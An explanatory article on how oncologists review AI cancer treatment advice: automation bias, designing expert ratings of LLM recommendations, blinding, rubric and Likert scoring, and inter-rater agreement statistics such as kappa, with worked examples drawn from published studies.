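# Clinician Review of AI Cancer Recommendations: Expert Rating, Automation Bias and Oversight

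## How AI advice enters cancer care and where clinicians review it

Cancer clinicians use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarize patient records, look up treatments, estimate how a disease will progress and read scans. Much of this software is for decision support, which means it gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient but leaves the decision to them. Many of the newer tools use a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and writes answers in ordinary language. All of these systems make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is to have a doctor check the output.

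Clinicians check AI advice in two ways. In an expert rating, they score a sample of AI outputs to judge the tool, and no patient's care depends on the score. In point-of-care review, a clinician checks one AI output about a real patient before acting on it. A cancer service that relies on either needs to know how many errors that check stops, which depends partly on how cancer decisions are made and on what the clinician has to check.

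### The treatment decision

Doctors choose a cancer treatment based on a few facts, any one of which can change the plan. The tumor's type is the organ and kind of cell it grew from. Its stage, usually a number from I to IV, records how far it has spread. Biomarkers are measurable features of the tumor, such as a gene mutation or a protein on the cell surface, and some of them predict whether a drug will work. Earlier treatments matter because a cancer that grew during treatment with a drug will often resist that drug afterwards, and because some drugs have a lifetime dose limit. Fitness matters because a regimen that one patient tolerates can kill another with heart failure. Doctors also consider what the patient wants.

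Suppose a woman has non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common form of lung cancer, and it has spread to her bones. If her tumor has one of the common mutations in the EGFR gene, guidelines favor treatment based on a tablet that blocks the mutated protein. If it has no such mutation but has a high level of a protein called PD-L1, immunotherapy is a standard choice. Some tumors have both, and then the mutation normally determines the treatment. An oncologist who has read the PD-L1 result but not the EGFR result can therefore reason soundly and still choose the wrong drug.

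Treatment guidelines turn research into options for each combination of cancer type, stage, biomarker and earlier treatment. Expert panels write them, in the United States most prominently for the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, and revise many several times a year, so an LLM trained on last year's text can give outdated answers. Connecting a tool to the current guidelines also takes work. Gallagher (2026), in *AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says*, reports from a conference of oncology leaders that OpenEvidence, a company whose software answers doctors' clinical questions, needed a new vision model and six to eight months of quality assurance to add the network's guidelines.

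Many patients' treatment plans go through a tumor board, also called a multidisciplinary team meeting (MDT). Surgeons, medical oncologists, radiation oncologists, radiologists and pathologists review the same scans and tissue results, debate the options and agree on a plan. Guidelines often list several acceptable options, so two competent boards can recommend different treatments for the same patient. The board's plan is also advice, which the treating clinician must present to the patient, who may refuse it.

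### What the AI produces

AI can enter this process at almost any point, and its outputs differ in how easily a clinician can check them.

Record summaries condense a patient's file. Puneeth Indurlal of American Oncology Network, a panelist in Gallagher's report, described software that pulls data from PDFs, images and scattered sources into a single chart, so that clinicians can find key details faster in hundreds of pages of hospital notes. The dangerous errors in these summaries often involve missing information. Indurlal warned that an AI agent that cannot find a biomarker should flag the gap and not treat it as a negative result. In the lung cancer case, a summary that changed "no EGFR report found" to "EGFR negative" would steer the oncologist toward immunotherapy with no visible sign of the error.

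Treatment recommendations go further and propose what to do. Johnetta Blakely, an oncologist at Tennessee Oncology who also spoke on the panel, practices in a rural area where she now sees cancers she once rarely treated. She uses OpenEvidence to compare its answers with what colleagues tell her. This is a sensible use, but clinicians most want advice in the areas they know least about, where they are also least able to notice that it is wrong.

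Outcome predictions estimate, for example, the chance that a cancer will return or that a drug will shrink it. A clinician can check whether the software used the right stage and age, but checking the estimate itself requires outcomes from a large group of patients. If cancer returns in one patient with a predicted 20% risk of recurrence, that does not prove the estimate wrong.

AI image-reading tools mark suspicious areas on scans, grade them, or outline organs and tumors for radiotherapy planning. This is the oldest and most regulated form of AI advice in cancer care. Radiology accounts for 76% of the 1,430 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration authorized between 1995 and 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Image reading also has the strongest evidence of benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a narrative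 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a Swedish trial of mammography screening with 105,934 participants. Radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%.

That result does not carry over to written treatment advice. Sánchez suggests this is because a radiologist can check a marked region with little effort by looking at it, whereas checking a conclusion in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching it unaided. He offers this as a hypothesis and cites no trial that tested it. The hypothesis is plausible, and if it holds, review should be weakest for the kind of output that cancer services have adopted most recently.

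### How many clinicians use these tools

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, most clinicians who responded had used AI in their work, but far fewer had used it for decisions about patients. The largest survey, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), covered 1,692 US physicians in all specialties in early 2026. Of these physicians, 72% had incorporated at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48% in 2024, though the AMA changed its answer options in between. The survey's headline figure of 81% counts "awareness or use" and includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, compared with 28% for chart summaries and 17% for help with diagnosis.

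Figures for oncology alone come from smaller groups. In *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology*, Kaddu-Mulindwa, Mao and colleagues (2026) invited all 42 oncologists in Luxembourg to take a survey, and 25 responded. All 25 had used an LLM for something, five (20%) said they used one for clinical decision support, and 22 had no formal AI training. The 20% figure is uncertain because respondents sorted their own use into undefined categories, and the paper's discussion describes the decision-support use as mostly documentation.

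In *Knowledge and Use of Artificial Intelligence Among Oncology Faculty and Trainees*, Schadler, Klopp and colleagues (2026) found that 58% of 227 respondents at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas used AI several times a month or more, while 15% never used it. Summarizing research was among the most common tasks. Only four people mentioned clinical decision support or trial eligibility, all in free-text answers. Radiation oncology differs in that its main use of AI is routine. In the *ROECSG report*, a 2025 survey of 80 US radiation oncology staff, 85% used AI, mainly to outline organs and tumors on planning scans.

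Some AI use in cancer care happens without the hospital's knowledge. The Association of Cancer Care Centers surveyed 168 US cancer-care staff between May and August 2025, and its report, *The AI That's Already Here*, found that 55% used AI tools their organizations had never approved. In focus groups, clinicians described using AI to summarize patient histories before appointments and review literature before tumor boards. An LLM can shape what a specialist argues at these meetings without colleagues knowing. Of eight AI skills, survey respondents rated themselves lowest on critically evaluating an AI system, at 2.67 out of 5.

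People who answer surveys about AI are probably more enthusiastic about it than those who don't (about one in ten replied at MD Anderson), so these percentages are likely too high for the months they cover. They may also already be out of date, because the AMA's figures suggest that use is growing fast.

### Rating a tool and reviewing one recommendation

Clinicians review AI output in both expert rating and point-of-care review, but the two settings differ in nearly everything that affects whether a clinician notices a mistake. Evidence about one may therefore not apply to the other.

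| | Expert rating | Point-of-care review |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Judge whether a tool is good enough | Decide what to do for one patient |
| Time | Whatever the study allows, away from the clinic | Minutes, among other tasks |
| What the clinician sees | Many outputs, often about written cases, with a scoring sheet | One output, the patient's record and the patient |
| If an error slips through | The tool scores too well, and a service may adopt it | The patient may get the wrong treatment |

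Unlike a rater working from a one-page case description, a clinician at the point of care can open the original pathology report, telephone the laboratory or ask the patient what happened with the last drug. But she does not see how the AI performs across many cases. Sánchez gives an example from outside oncology, a commercial sepsis prediction model that hundreds of US hospitals had installed before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers evaluated it across 38,455 hospitalizations, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes. Doctors and nurses had worked with its alerts without recognizing how poorly it performed, because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

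She is also under pressure to save time, which is a large part of why clinicians use these tools, and a full check uses up some of the time saved. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals, 56 regular users of generative AI estimated that it saved them 26 minutes of documentation a day. They reported checking about 70% of its outputs line by line before entering them into the record, although 36 of the 56 had already encountered at least one clinically relevant error. These are self-reports from a small group outside oncology, and people tend to overstate their own diligence, so the real share may be lower. Expert raters don't have this reason to skip lines, because reading and scoring the outputs is their whole task.

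The stakes also differ. Blakely told the panel that she considers herself responsible for any order that carries her name. Raters don't sign orders, and a mistake in their scores affects patients only later, by influencing a decision to buy or keep the tool.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. An oncologist shows this bias when she reads "EGFR negative" in an AI summary and prescribes without opening the laboratory report, even if the summary is correct. The bias produces two kinds of mistake.

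A commission error means following wrong automated advice. Sánchez's review describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from an AI product. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong, and accuracy fell sharply on those cases, even among very experienced readers. An omission error means missing something because the automated system didn't flag it. The review also describes a study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. When the AI had failed to mark a cancer, the readers were less likely to detect it with AI support than without it.

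Both studies compared the same readers' work with and without the misleading output. That comparison is essential because a clinician who approves a wrong recommendation may not know the right answer, in which case she would have erred alone. Automation bias is the extra error that the machine's output causes. Whether the advice comes from a machine may matter little. Sánchez cites an experiment in which identical wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

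The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named it as automated monitoring spread through cockpits in the 1980s and 1990s. In simulator studies, professional pilots missed events that the automation had failed to report and shut down a working engine after a false fire warning. Researchers later documented the same pattern in clinical decision support. The parallel is limited because a pilot can usually check a warning against another instrument within seconds, while an oncologist may wait months to learn whether a treatment was wrong.

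Clinicians can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting correct automated advice, often after seeing the system err. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015, after experiments in which people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when it forecast better than a human. For example, an oncologist who has caught a tool recommending an outdated drug might later dismiss its correct finding that a lung cancer patient has an EGFR mutation, and give the patient immunotherapy. Something similar may explain the results of a trial of 50 physicians that Sánchez reviews. Access to the LLM GPT-4 barely changed the physicians' diagnostic scores (76% with it, 74% without), although the model alone scored 92%. The trial's investigators suggested, among other explanations, that physicians had dismissed correct suggestions, but they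 tested none of these explanations.

Any estimate of how much safety review provides has to count both the wrong recommendations clinicians accept and the right ones they reject. Imagine, with invented numbers, a tool that gives 100 treatment recommendations, ten of them wrong. Reviewers who catch six of the ten leave four bad plans in place. If they also override, or depart from, nine of the 90 good recommendations and choose something worse, review has improved six plans and worsened nine. Doing this calculation for a real tool requires knowing how often the tool is wrong, how often reviewers notice its errors, and how often they reject correct advice. A well-designed expert rating can estimate how often the tool is wrong. Measuring the other two requires observing clinicians at work on recommendations whose correctness someone else has already established.

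## Designing an expert rating of AI cancer recommendations

An expert rating summarizes clinicians' judgments as a number, such as the share of a tool's answers they rate mostly or completely accurate. That number depends on the cases, the raters and the questions on the scoring sheet, as well as on the tool. Designers usually choose the cases first, then the standard for a right answer, the raters and the scoring sheet.

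### Real or invented cases

Fictional cases raise no privacy problem and let the designers set the difficulty. Benary, Wang and colleagues (2023) created ten fictional patients for a study at the Charité hospital in Berlin, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Decision Support in Personalized Oncology*. The patients had 59 genetic alterations in total, most of which fell outside current guidelines. The study needed no ethics review because it used no patient data.

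Invented cases are tidier than real records because they contain only what their author thought relevant, usually in a sensible order. *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* (Viculin, Vrdoljak and colleagues, 2026) used the files that a tumor board at the University Hospital of Split in Croatia had received for 100 lung cancer cases. The files contained word-for-word radiology and pathology reports and laboratory values in varying formats, and some listed findings out of chronological order. In 38 cases, doctors had not yet finished staging the cancer. The researchers removed names and replaced exact ages with age brackets before sending the files to the AI models.

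Real cases can also be unrealistically complete. In *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026) drew 72 cases from a private clinic in Curitiba, Brazil, but accepted only patients whose records had enough staging and biomarker information and a clearly stated decision. Medical students then condensed each record into a structured summary. The selection criteria exclude many patients whose records have gaps, so the rating provides little evidence of how a tool handles a missing biomarker.

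The mix of cases also matters. Consecutive patients, like those in Split, resemble the patients a service will see. Almeida and colleagues instead took 18 patients from each of the four cancer stages, which gave them enough difficult cases to compare. The AI systems averaged 0.545 out of 1 for stage I and 0.441 for stage III. In a clinic that treats mostly early cancers, a single average would hide the weaker performance on stage III.

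### What the AI and the raters see

A fair rating gives the AI the information it would have in use, and gives the same information to any clinician it is compared with. This is hard to arrange. The models in the Split study read written radiology reports, whereas a tumor board normally has the scans. Rating studies also often leave out the results of a physical examination or endoscopy, which clinicians usually have, according to *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023), a review of how to judge AI-drawn organ outlines and radiotherapy plans. A rater without these results may mark down a choice that the results would have justified.

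In one of the Berlin cases, a single missing test result affected what the human expert recommended. The patient had a salivary duct cancer with mutations in two genes, HRAS and PIK3CA. Tumors with both mutations usually carry the androgen receptor, which hormone-blocking drugs can target. The expert didn't suggest such a drug because the case file contained no receptor test. An LLM suggested one anyway, and tumor board members judged the idea useful. The expert might well have suggested it too if the file had included the test.

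Designers also have to fix the model version, the instructions it receives and the number of times it answers each case. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a paper on radiology research, notes that an LLM can answer the same question differently each time because it generates text partly by random sampling. Viculin and colleagues ran each case once per model, which prevented them from picking the better of several answers but left unknown how often a second run would have recommended a different treatment.

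### The standard for a right answer

Raters need a reference standard, the answer that a study treats as correct, to judge whether a recommendation is wrong. Designers can take this standard from several sources.

Reviewers can check AI recommendations against guidelines, which are public and specific. Zhai, Bar and colleagues (2025), in *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, had specialists judge answers about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, against guidelines they expected to be current in June 2024. Official rules expose clear mistakes. For example, three of the five AI systems recommended the drugs teclistamab or elranatamab for patients who had received two or three earlier treatments, although US regulators had approved them only for patients who had received at least four. Guidelines help less when they list several acceptable options, and not at all when they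 don't cover the patient's situation.

AI recommendations can be scored against the decisions of a tumor board or treating oncologist, as Almeida and colleagues did. Such a decision is available for every real patient, but one clinic's decisions reflect its own habits and resources, so a tool can lose points for an equally good alternative. For the same reason, agreement with clinicians, or concordance, is limited evidence of quality.

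A single expert's answer is cheaper still, and the Berlin study shows the risk. Benary and colleagues asked one physician per patient to list treatment options and compared the lists from four LLMs with the physician's. They measured precision, the share of an LLM's options that were also on the physician's list, and recall, the share of the physician's options that the LLM found. The F1 score combines the two:

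F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect match has an F1 score of 1, and the four LLMs scored between 0.04 and 0.19. But this scoring counted any useful idea that the physician had missed, including the hormone-blocking drug, as an error. Despite these low scores, the board found at least one helpful LLM suggestion for every patient.

A consensus of several specialists, reached before they see any AI output, reduces the influence of one person's habits but takes the most expert time. The remaining option is to have no reference and rely on the raters' own judgment. Viculin and colleagues did this because they wanted to grade the tumor board's decisions as well as the AI's. If they had treated the board's decisions as correct, no model could have scored higher than the board. Without a reference, however, the result depends entirely on the raters.

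### Who rates, and how many

Raters need to know the particular cancer well and have no stake in the result. In the Split study, the raters were two lung oncologists with 7 and 10 years of experience after residency. They came from hospitals in Mostar and Osijek, so they were not grading their own hospital's board.

Specialists often disagree, so one rater is too few. Baroudi and colleagues report that studies of automated radiotherapy plans commonly use at least three radiation oncologists, and warn that one reviewer's opinion is unlikely to represent all physicians. In one study they describe, three physicians each picked the plan they preferred from 20 pairs, and all three agreed on only half the pairs.

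Designers can then average the scores or have the raters discuss their differences and agree on a grade, as the two lung oncologists did. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also let one person's standards prevail. Before they talked, one oncologist gave the tumor board's decisions an average of 4.26 out of 5 and the other gave 3.30. The lower figure may be a misprint, since its confidence interval runs from 3.23 to 4.15. The final grades averaged about 4.24, close to the more generous oncologist's initial average. Reporting the scores from before and after the discussion, as this study did, lets readers see such a shift.

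Time is the main reason panels stay small. In a study by Almeida and colleagues, an oncologist took 15 hours and 45 minutes to check every claim in ten AI answers, or about an hour and 35 minutes per answer. At that pace, three raters would need a combined total of more than 470 hours to each check 100 answers. Most ratings are quicker judgments, which makes it easier for a rater to miss a false detail.

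### Blinding

Raters who know that a recommendation came from an AI may score it lower because they distrust AI, or higher because they want the tool to succeed. Blinding hides the source from them. Zhai and colleagues removed the names of the AI systems and put all answers in the same font and layout. None of their raters reported recognizing a system.

Hiding whether a text came from a machine or a person is harder. Benary and colleagues tested whether reviewers could tell the difference. For each fictional patient, they gave members of the hospital's molecular tumor board, which interprets unusual genetic findings, three unlabeled lists of treatments. One came from the human expert, another contained options that at least two LLMs had proposed, and the last contained LLM options that came with a trial number or a publication. The members rated how likely each list was to come from an AI,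 from 0 (extremely unlikely) to 10 (extremely likely).

Members rated how likely each list was to have come from AI, giving the two AI lists medians of 7.5 and 8.0 and the human list 2.0. In 37 of 43 answers, they said they would most likely pursue the human list. Since they had largely identified the source, some of that preference could be prejudice against AI. But a major clue was the AI lists' weak references, which were a real fault. Of the 85 clinical trial numbers that ChatGPT supplied, 27 did not exist.

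These results are now mainly of historical interest. When the researchers later tried a newer version of ChatGPT, it invented only one of 17 trial numbers. But better references don't guarantee that blinding works. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared ChatGPT with physicians on questions about medicines, and all three blinded evaluators could reliably pick out the AI's answers. The evaluators had also written the paper, which gave them another reason for bias.

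In the Split study, the graders saw the board's decision and the two AI outputs without labels. But the scoring sheet had four scores for each AI output and a separate "Overall Grade of MDT" for the board's decision, so the graders presumably had to know which text was the board's to fill it in. The blinding therefore probably didn't work for comparing the models with the board, though it may have worked for comparing the two models with each other. The paper doesn't report whether anyone asked the graders to guess the source of each text.

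Asking raters to guess each answer's source after they finish scoring takes little time and shows whether the blinding worked. Designers can also rewrite all the answers in one style and length, but rewriting may remove or introduce errors, and raters no longer see the text that a clinician would see.

### Four ways to score a recommendation

Suppose a woman has lung adenocarcinoma, a common type of non-small-cell lung cancer, that has spread to her liver. Her record shows a PD-L1 level of 80% and lists the EGFR test as pending. An AI tool recommends starting the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab, checking her thyroid function before the first dose, doing a brain MRI and doing another CT scan after nine weeks.

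As in the earlier lung cancer example, an EGFR mutation would normally decide the treatment despite the high PD-L1 level, so the tool should have waited for the pending result. The table below gives invented but plausible scores for this recommendation.

| Method | What the rater does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Likert ratings | Scores each quality from 1 to 5 | Accuracy 3, completeness 3, clarity 5 |
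| Side-by-side preference | Chooses the better of two answers | Beats an answer that also ignores the test and proposes an outdated drug; loses to one that waits for the result |
| Checklist of required points (rubric) | Marks each point as present or absent | 0.10 out of 1 |
| Acceptability scale | Judges how much editing the answer needs | Usable after minor edits |

**Likert ratings** are ordered scales, commonly from 1 to 5. They are quick and can cover several qualities, but raters may interpret the numbers differently. One oncologist might give a treatment plan 4 for accuracy because three of its four instructions are sound. Another might give it 2 because the fourth, the choice of drug, matters most. Written definitions for each number reduce this problem. Scores can also bunch near the top of the scale, making good tools hard to tell apart.

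With **side-by-side preference**, raters pick the better of two answers, so they don't have to agree on what a score of 4 means. This is useful for choosing between two tools, but it can't show that either is good enough, because the better answer may still be dangerous.

**A rubric** lists what a good answer must contain and what it must not contain, with points for each. Almeida and colleagues used values from -10 to +10 and a formula from HealthBench, a medical benchmark by OpenAI. A case's score is the total points for all the criteria that the answer meets, including negative ones, divided by the maximum number of positive points. The pembrolizumab plan could have this rubric:

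| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for the EGFR result before choosing a drug | +10 | No |
| Identifies pembrolizumab as an option at this PD-L1 level | +5 | Yes |
| Arranges an MRI scan of the brain | +3 | Yes |
| Checks thyroid function before immunotherapy | +2 | Yes |
| Starts immunotherapy while the EGFR result is pending | -8 | Yes |

The score is (5 + 3 + 2 - 8) ÷ (10 + 5 + 3 + 2), or 0.10. Without the penalty in the last row, the same plan would score 0.50, so the result depends heavily on the weights. But a rubric makes those weights public and shows which points an answer missed.

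Writing good criteria for every patient takes expert time. Almeida and colleagues had an LLM, Gemini 3.5 Flash, write them instead. They gave it the oncologists' actual decisions, which the AI systems under test did not receive, and it produced 1,147 criteria for the 72 cases. Another automated step then judged whether each answer met each criterion. The best system scored 0.594. The researchers acknowledge that such criteria can omit important points or carry the wrong weights, and that they have not yet compared the criteria with ones written by physicians. Gemini 3.5 Flash was also one of the models under test, so the scores may reflect that model's standard for a good answer.

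**Acceptability scales** come from radiotherapy, where clinicians correct the outlines that AI tools draw. Baroudi and colleagues recommend a version that MD Anderson Cancer Center used:

- 5: usable as is
- 4: minor edits that are not necessary, such as differences of style
- 3: minor edits that are necessary
- 2: major edits, so that the clinician would rather start from scratch
- 1: unusable

This scale measures how much work the tool leaves for clinicians, which matters to them. It fits written advice less well, because a short edit can make a large clinical difference. Adding "wait for the EGFR result" to the pembrolizumab plan takes seconds, so it counts as minor by editing time, but it may change the patient's treatment completely. A service that adapts the scale for text should sort edits by what would happen to the patient without them.

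### One set of answers, several verdicts

Zhai and colleagues show how much these methods can differ. They tested five AI systems on 50 myeloma scenarios that covered diagnosis, first treatment, relapse, special situations and new drugs. The three general-purpose LLMs were OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Myelo, a chatbot from the International Myeloma Foundation, looked up outside information before answering. HopeAI, a commercial system, also extracted and combined evidence from clinical trials.

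Three hematologist-oncologists scored all 250 answers. They rated each answer's accuracy, relevance and comprehensiveness on four-point scales, and marked yes or no for whether it contained fabricated information and whether it was ready for clinical use without editing. They also ranked the five answers to each scenario.

| System | Mostly or completely accurate | Contained fabricated information | Ready to use without editing |
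|---|---|---|---|
| HopeAI | 82.0% | 5.3% | 25.3% |
| o1-preview | 64.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Myelo | 58.7% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.0% | 10.0% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.0% | 8.0% | 4.0% |

HopeAI also ranked first in two-thirds of the evaluations. A vendor could truthfully advertise it as the experts' top choice, with 82% accuracy, even though the same experts wanted to edit or verify about three-quarters of its answers before use.

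The paper's corresponding author, Will Ma, works for HopeAI and owns equity in it, as does another author. The company's product was among the systems rated and came first. As precautions, the researchers finalized the scenarios before testing the systems, used raters with no financial ties to the company, and had statisticians at outside institutions analyze the data. These steps make biased scoring less likely, but the researchers could still have chosen scenarios or scoring dimensions that suited the product.

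The paper also contains inconsistencies. It says all the answers date from June 2024, but gives o1-preview's release date as September 12, 2024. It describes the general-purpose LLMs as working without outside sources, but also mentions their live search functions. The first-place shares total 124%, which would require frequent ties that the paper doesn't describe. The low ready-to-use rates are more believable than HopeAI's lead, because a company has little reason to understate its own product. The models are now old, so the percentages don't describe current tools.

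### Recording harm

None of the five dimensions in the myeloma study measured harm directly, and some of the most worrying errors appear only in the raters' comments. For example, four of the five systems recommended belantamab mafodotin, which its maker had withdrawn from the market. Raters may not report this error when asked about fabricated information, since the drug is real. They need separate questions for invented facts, outdated advice, wrong recommendations and missing recommendations.

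Counting errors by type is a good start. The oncologist who checked ten answers for Almeida and colleagues found 75 errors, including 15 wrong or imprecise recommendations, 12 missing ones and 17 correct recommendations with the wrong justification. The count doesn't measure how badly any of these errors could have hurt a patient.

In the Split study, graders gave a single score for overall usefulness, and safety was one of several things they considered. The researchers later reviewed every case in which a model scored 2 or lower for treatment or usefulness. GPT-5-Thinking had three such cases out of 100, and DeepSeek-v3-r1 had 16 out of 100. An average score above 4 out of 5 would not reveal that, in one case, a model recommended immunotherapy for a patient with an aortic aneurysm and a blood clot in a major vessel and did not discuss the risk.

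In a better design, raters judge for each answer whether a patient could come to harm if a clinician followed it, how serious the harm would be, and which sentence would cause it. The study should then report how many answers at least one rater considered dangerous, as well as the average rating. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, which rated chatbot answers for patients, partly took this approach by making safety its main outcome and accuracy a secondary one.

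### Scoring an AI against a tumor board

Viculin and colleagues compared the models with the Split tumor board in two groups of 50 cases. The board decided the first group before its members knew about the study, and the second when they knew their decisions would be compared with AI recommendations. The board's grade was 4.14 in the first group and 4.34 in the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

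GPT-5-Thinking scored 4.90 in the first group and 4.79 in the second, and the researchers concluded that its quality exceeded the board's in both. But the board received one overall grade per case, while each model's score was the average of three grades, for further scans, further tissue tests and treatment. The models' grades for scans and tissue tests were close to the maximum.

The closest match to the board's overall grade is the models' single score for usefulness, and here the gap looks different:

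| | Board, overall grade | GPT-5-Thinking, usefulness | DeepSeek-v3-r1, usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board unaware of the study | 4.14 | 4.82 | 4.18 |
| Board aware of the study | 4.34 | 4.50 | 4.16 |

GPT-5-Thinking still leads in the second group, but its advantage shrinks from 0.45 points to 0.16, and DeepSeek-v3-r1 falls below the board. This comparison is still imperfect because the graders answered different questions. The researchers also told the models to write a case summary, diagnostic and treatment sections and discussion points, and to cite guidelines. They note that such checklist-style answers may score well. The study is good evidence that experienced oncologists found most of GPT-5-Thinking's recommendations acceptable, but weak evidence that the model makes better decisions than the board.

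### What reporting guidelines require

Readers can find problems like these only if a paper describes its methods in detail. Reporting guidelines are checklists of what authors should disclose. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* explains that older guidelines for medical AI don't fully fit LLMs, partly because an LLM's answers vary.

The most relevant guideline for ratings of AI advice is the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), which covers studies of chatbots that summarize medical evidence or give health advice. A panel of 48 experts developed it after consulting 531 people in several countries (CHART Collaborative, *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies*, 2025). It has 12 main items, which a companion paper, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), divides into 39 smaller ones. Six journals published the guideline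 simultaneously, according to the EQUATOR Network, which catalogs such guidelines.

*Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, a completed form, gives the wording of the items on raters. Authors must state how many people evaluated the chatbot, their characteristics, and whether they knew which chatbot they were assessing. They must also define the reference standard, describe the evaluation process and any patient involvement, and explain how they chose the sample size.

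Another guideline, TRIPOD-LLM, covers a wider range of LLM research and has separate modules for different kinds of study. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, for example, applied only the modules for evaluating an existing model, not those on development or clinical use.

These items call for disclosure but set no minimum standard. In the completed CHART form, the item on the reference standard is marked as not applicable because the study used none, and the paper explains why. A study with a single unblinded rater could also complete the items on raters by reporting this. The item on blinding covers only whether evaluators knew which chatbot they were assessing, so a paper can complete it without reporting whether evaluators could tell the AI's advice from a doctor's.

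## Measuring how far expert raters agree

If one oncologist calls an AI recommendation safe and another calls it unsafe, the tool's score depends on which of them the study recruited. Researchers therefore measure inter-rater reliability, which is how consistently different raters score the same outputs. Several statistics measure this, and they can give very different impressions of the same ratings, especially when errors are rare.

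### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of outputs that the raters scored identically. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement that happens by chance. Two raters who each called 94% of recommendations safe without reading any of them would still agree most of the time.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

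A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each category.

Suppose two oncologists judge the same 100 AI recommendations:

| | Second oncologist: safe | Second oncologist: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| First oncologist: safe | 90 | 4 |
| First oncologist: unsafe | 4 | 2 |

The two raters agree on 92 of the 100 recommendations. Each calls 94 safe and 6 unsafe, so by chance alone both would say "safe" 88.36% of the time (0.94 × 0.94) and both would say "unsafe" 0.36% of the time (0.06 × 0.06), for a total chance agreement of 88.72%. Kappa is (0.9200 − 0.8872) ÷ (1 − 0.8872), or 0.29.

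Kappa is only 0.29 despite 92% agreement because nearly all the recommendations are safe, so the oncologists would be expected to agree on 88.7% of them by chance. That leaves 11.3 percentage points for agreement beyond chance, of which the oncologists achieved 3.3. If half the recommendations had been unsafe and the oncologists had still agreed on 92%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.84.

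Researchers therefore shouldn't compare kappas from samples with very different error rates. But the low kappa here also reflects real disagreement about which recommendations are unsafe. When one of these oncologists calls a recommendation unsafe, the other agrees only two times out of six, and nearly all of their 92% agreement is on recommendations that neither called unsafe.

Published studies also show high agreement with a kappa near zero. *Using ChatGPT to evaluate cancer myths and misconceptions*, an early study of answers to common questions about cancer, reports 96.9% agreement on the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers but a kappa of −0.03. Kappa can fall slightly below zero when raters approve almost every answer and never reject the same one.

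A study of rare errors should therefore report more than kappa. The most useful addition is the full table of counts, from which readers can calculate the other agreement statistics. The next most useful is agreement for each category separately. For "unsafe", this is twice the number of shared flags divided by the two raters' combined total of flags, which gives 4 ÷ 12, or 33%. The same calculation for "safe" gives 96%. The study should also report a confidence interval for kappa, because so few flags determine the result. In this example the interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.65, so 100 recommendations are too few to show whether the oncologists agree well or hardly at all.

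Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and doesn't drop sharply when one category is rare. It gives 0.91 for these ratings. That is no more accurate a summary than 0.29, because it doesn't show how rarely the oncologists agree on which recommendations are dangerous.

### Ordered scores and larger panels

Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. On a five-point Likert scale, a 4 against a 5 would count the same as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights, two scores i and j on a scale with k categories earn this much credit:

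weight = 1 − |i − j| ÷ (k − 1)

On the five-point scale, identical scores get a weight of 1, a 4 against a 5 gets 0.75, and a 1 against a 5 gets 0. The rest of the calculation is the same as for kappa, with weighted agreement in place of exact agreement. Some researchers square the distance instead, which penalizes large gaps more heavily relative to small ones. A paper should state its weights because the result depends on them.

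Cohen's kappa and its weighted version compare two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number and still works when some raters skip some outputs. It is based on disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between scores that different raters gave the same output. Expected disagreement is the average distance between scores drawn at random from the whole study. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For numerical scores, it is usually the squared difference. Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha, suggested relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. Alpha is also 0.29 for the 100 recommendations above, so it doesn't solve the problem of rare errors.

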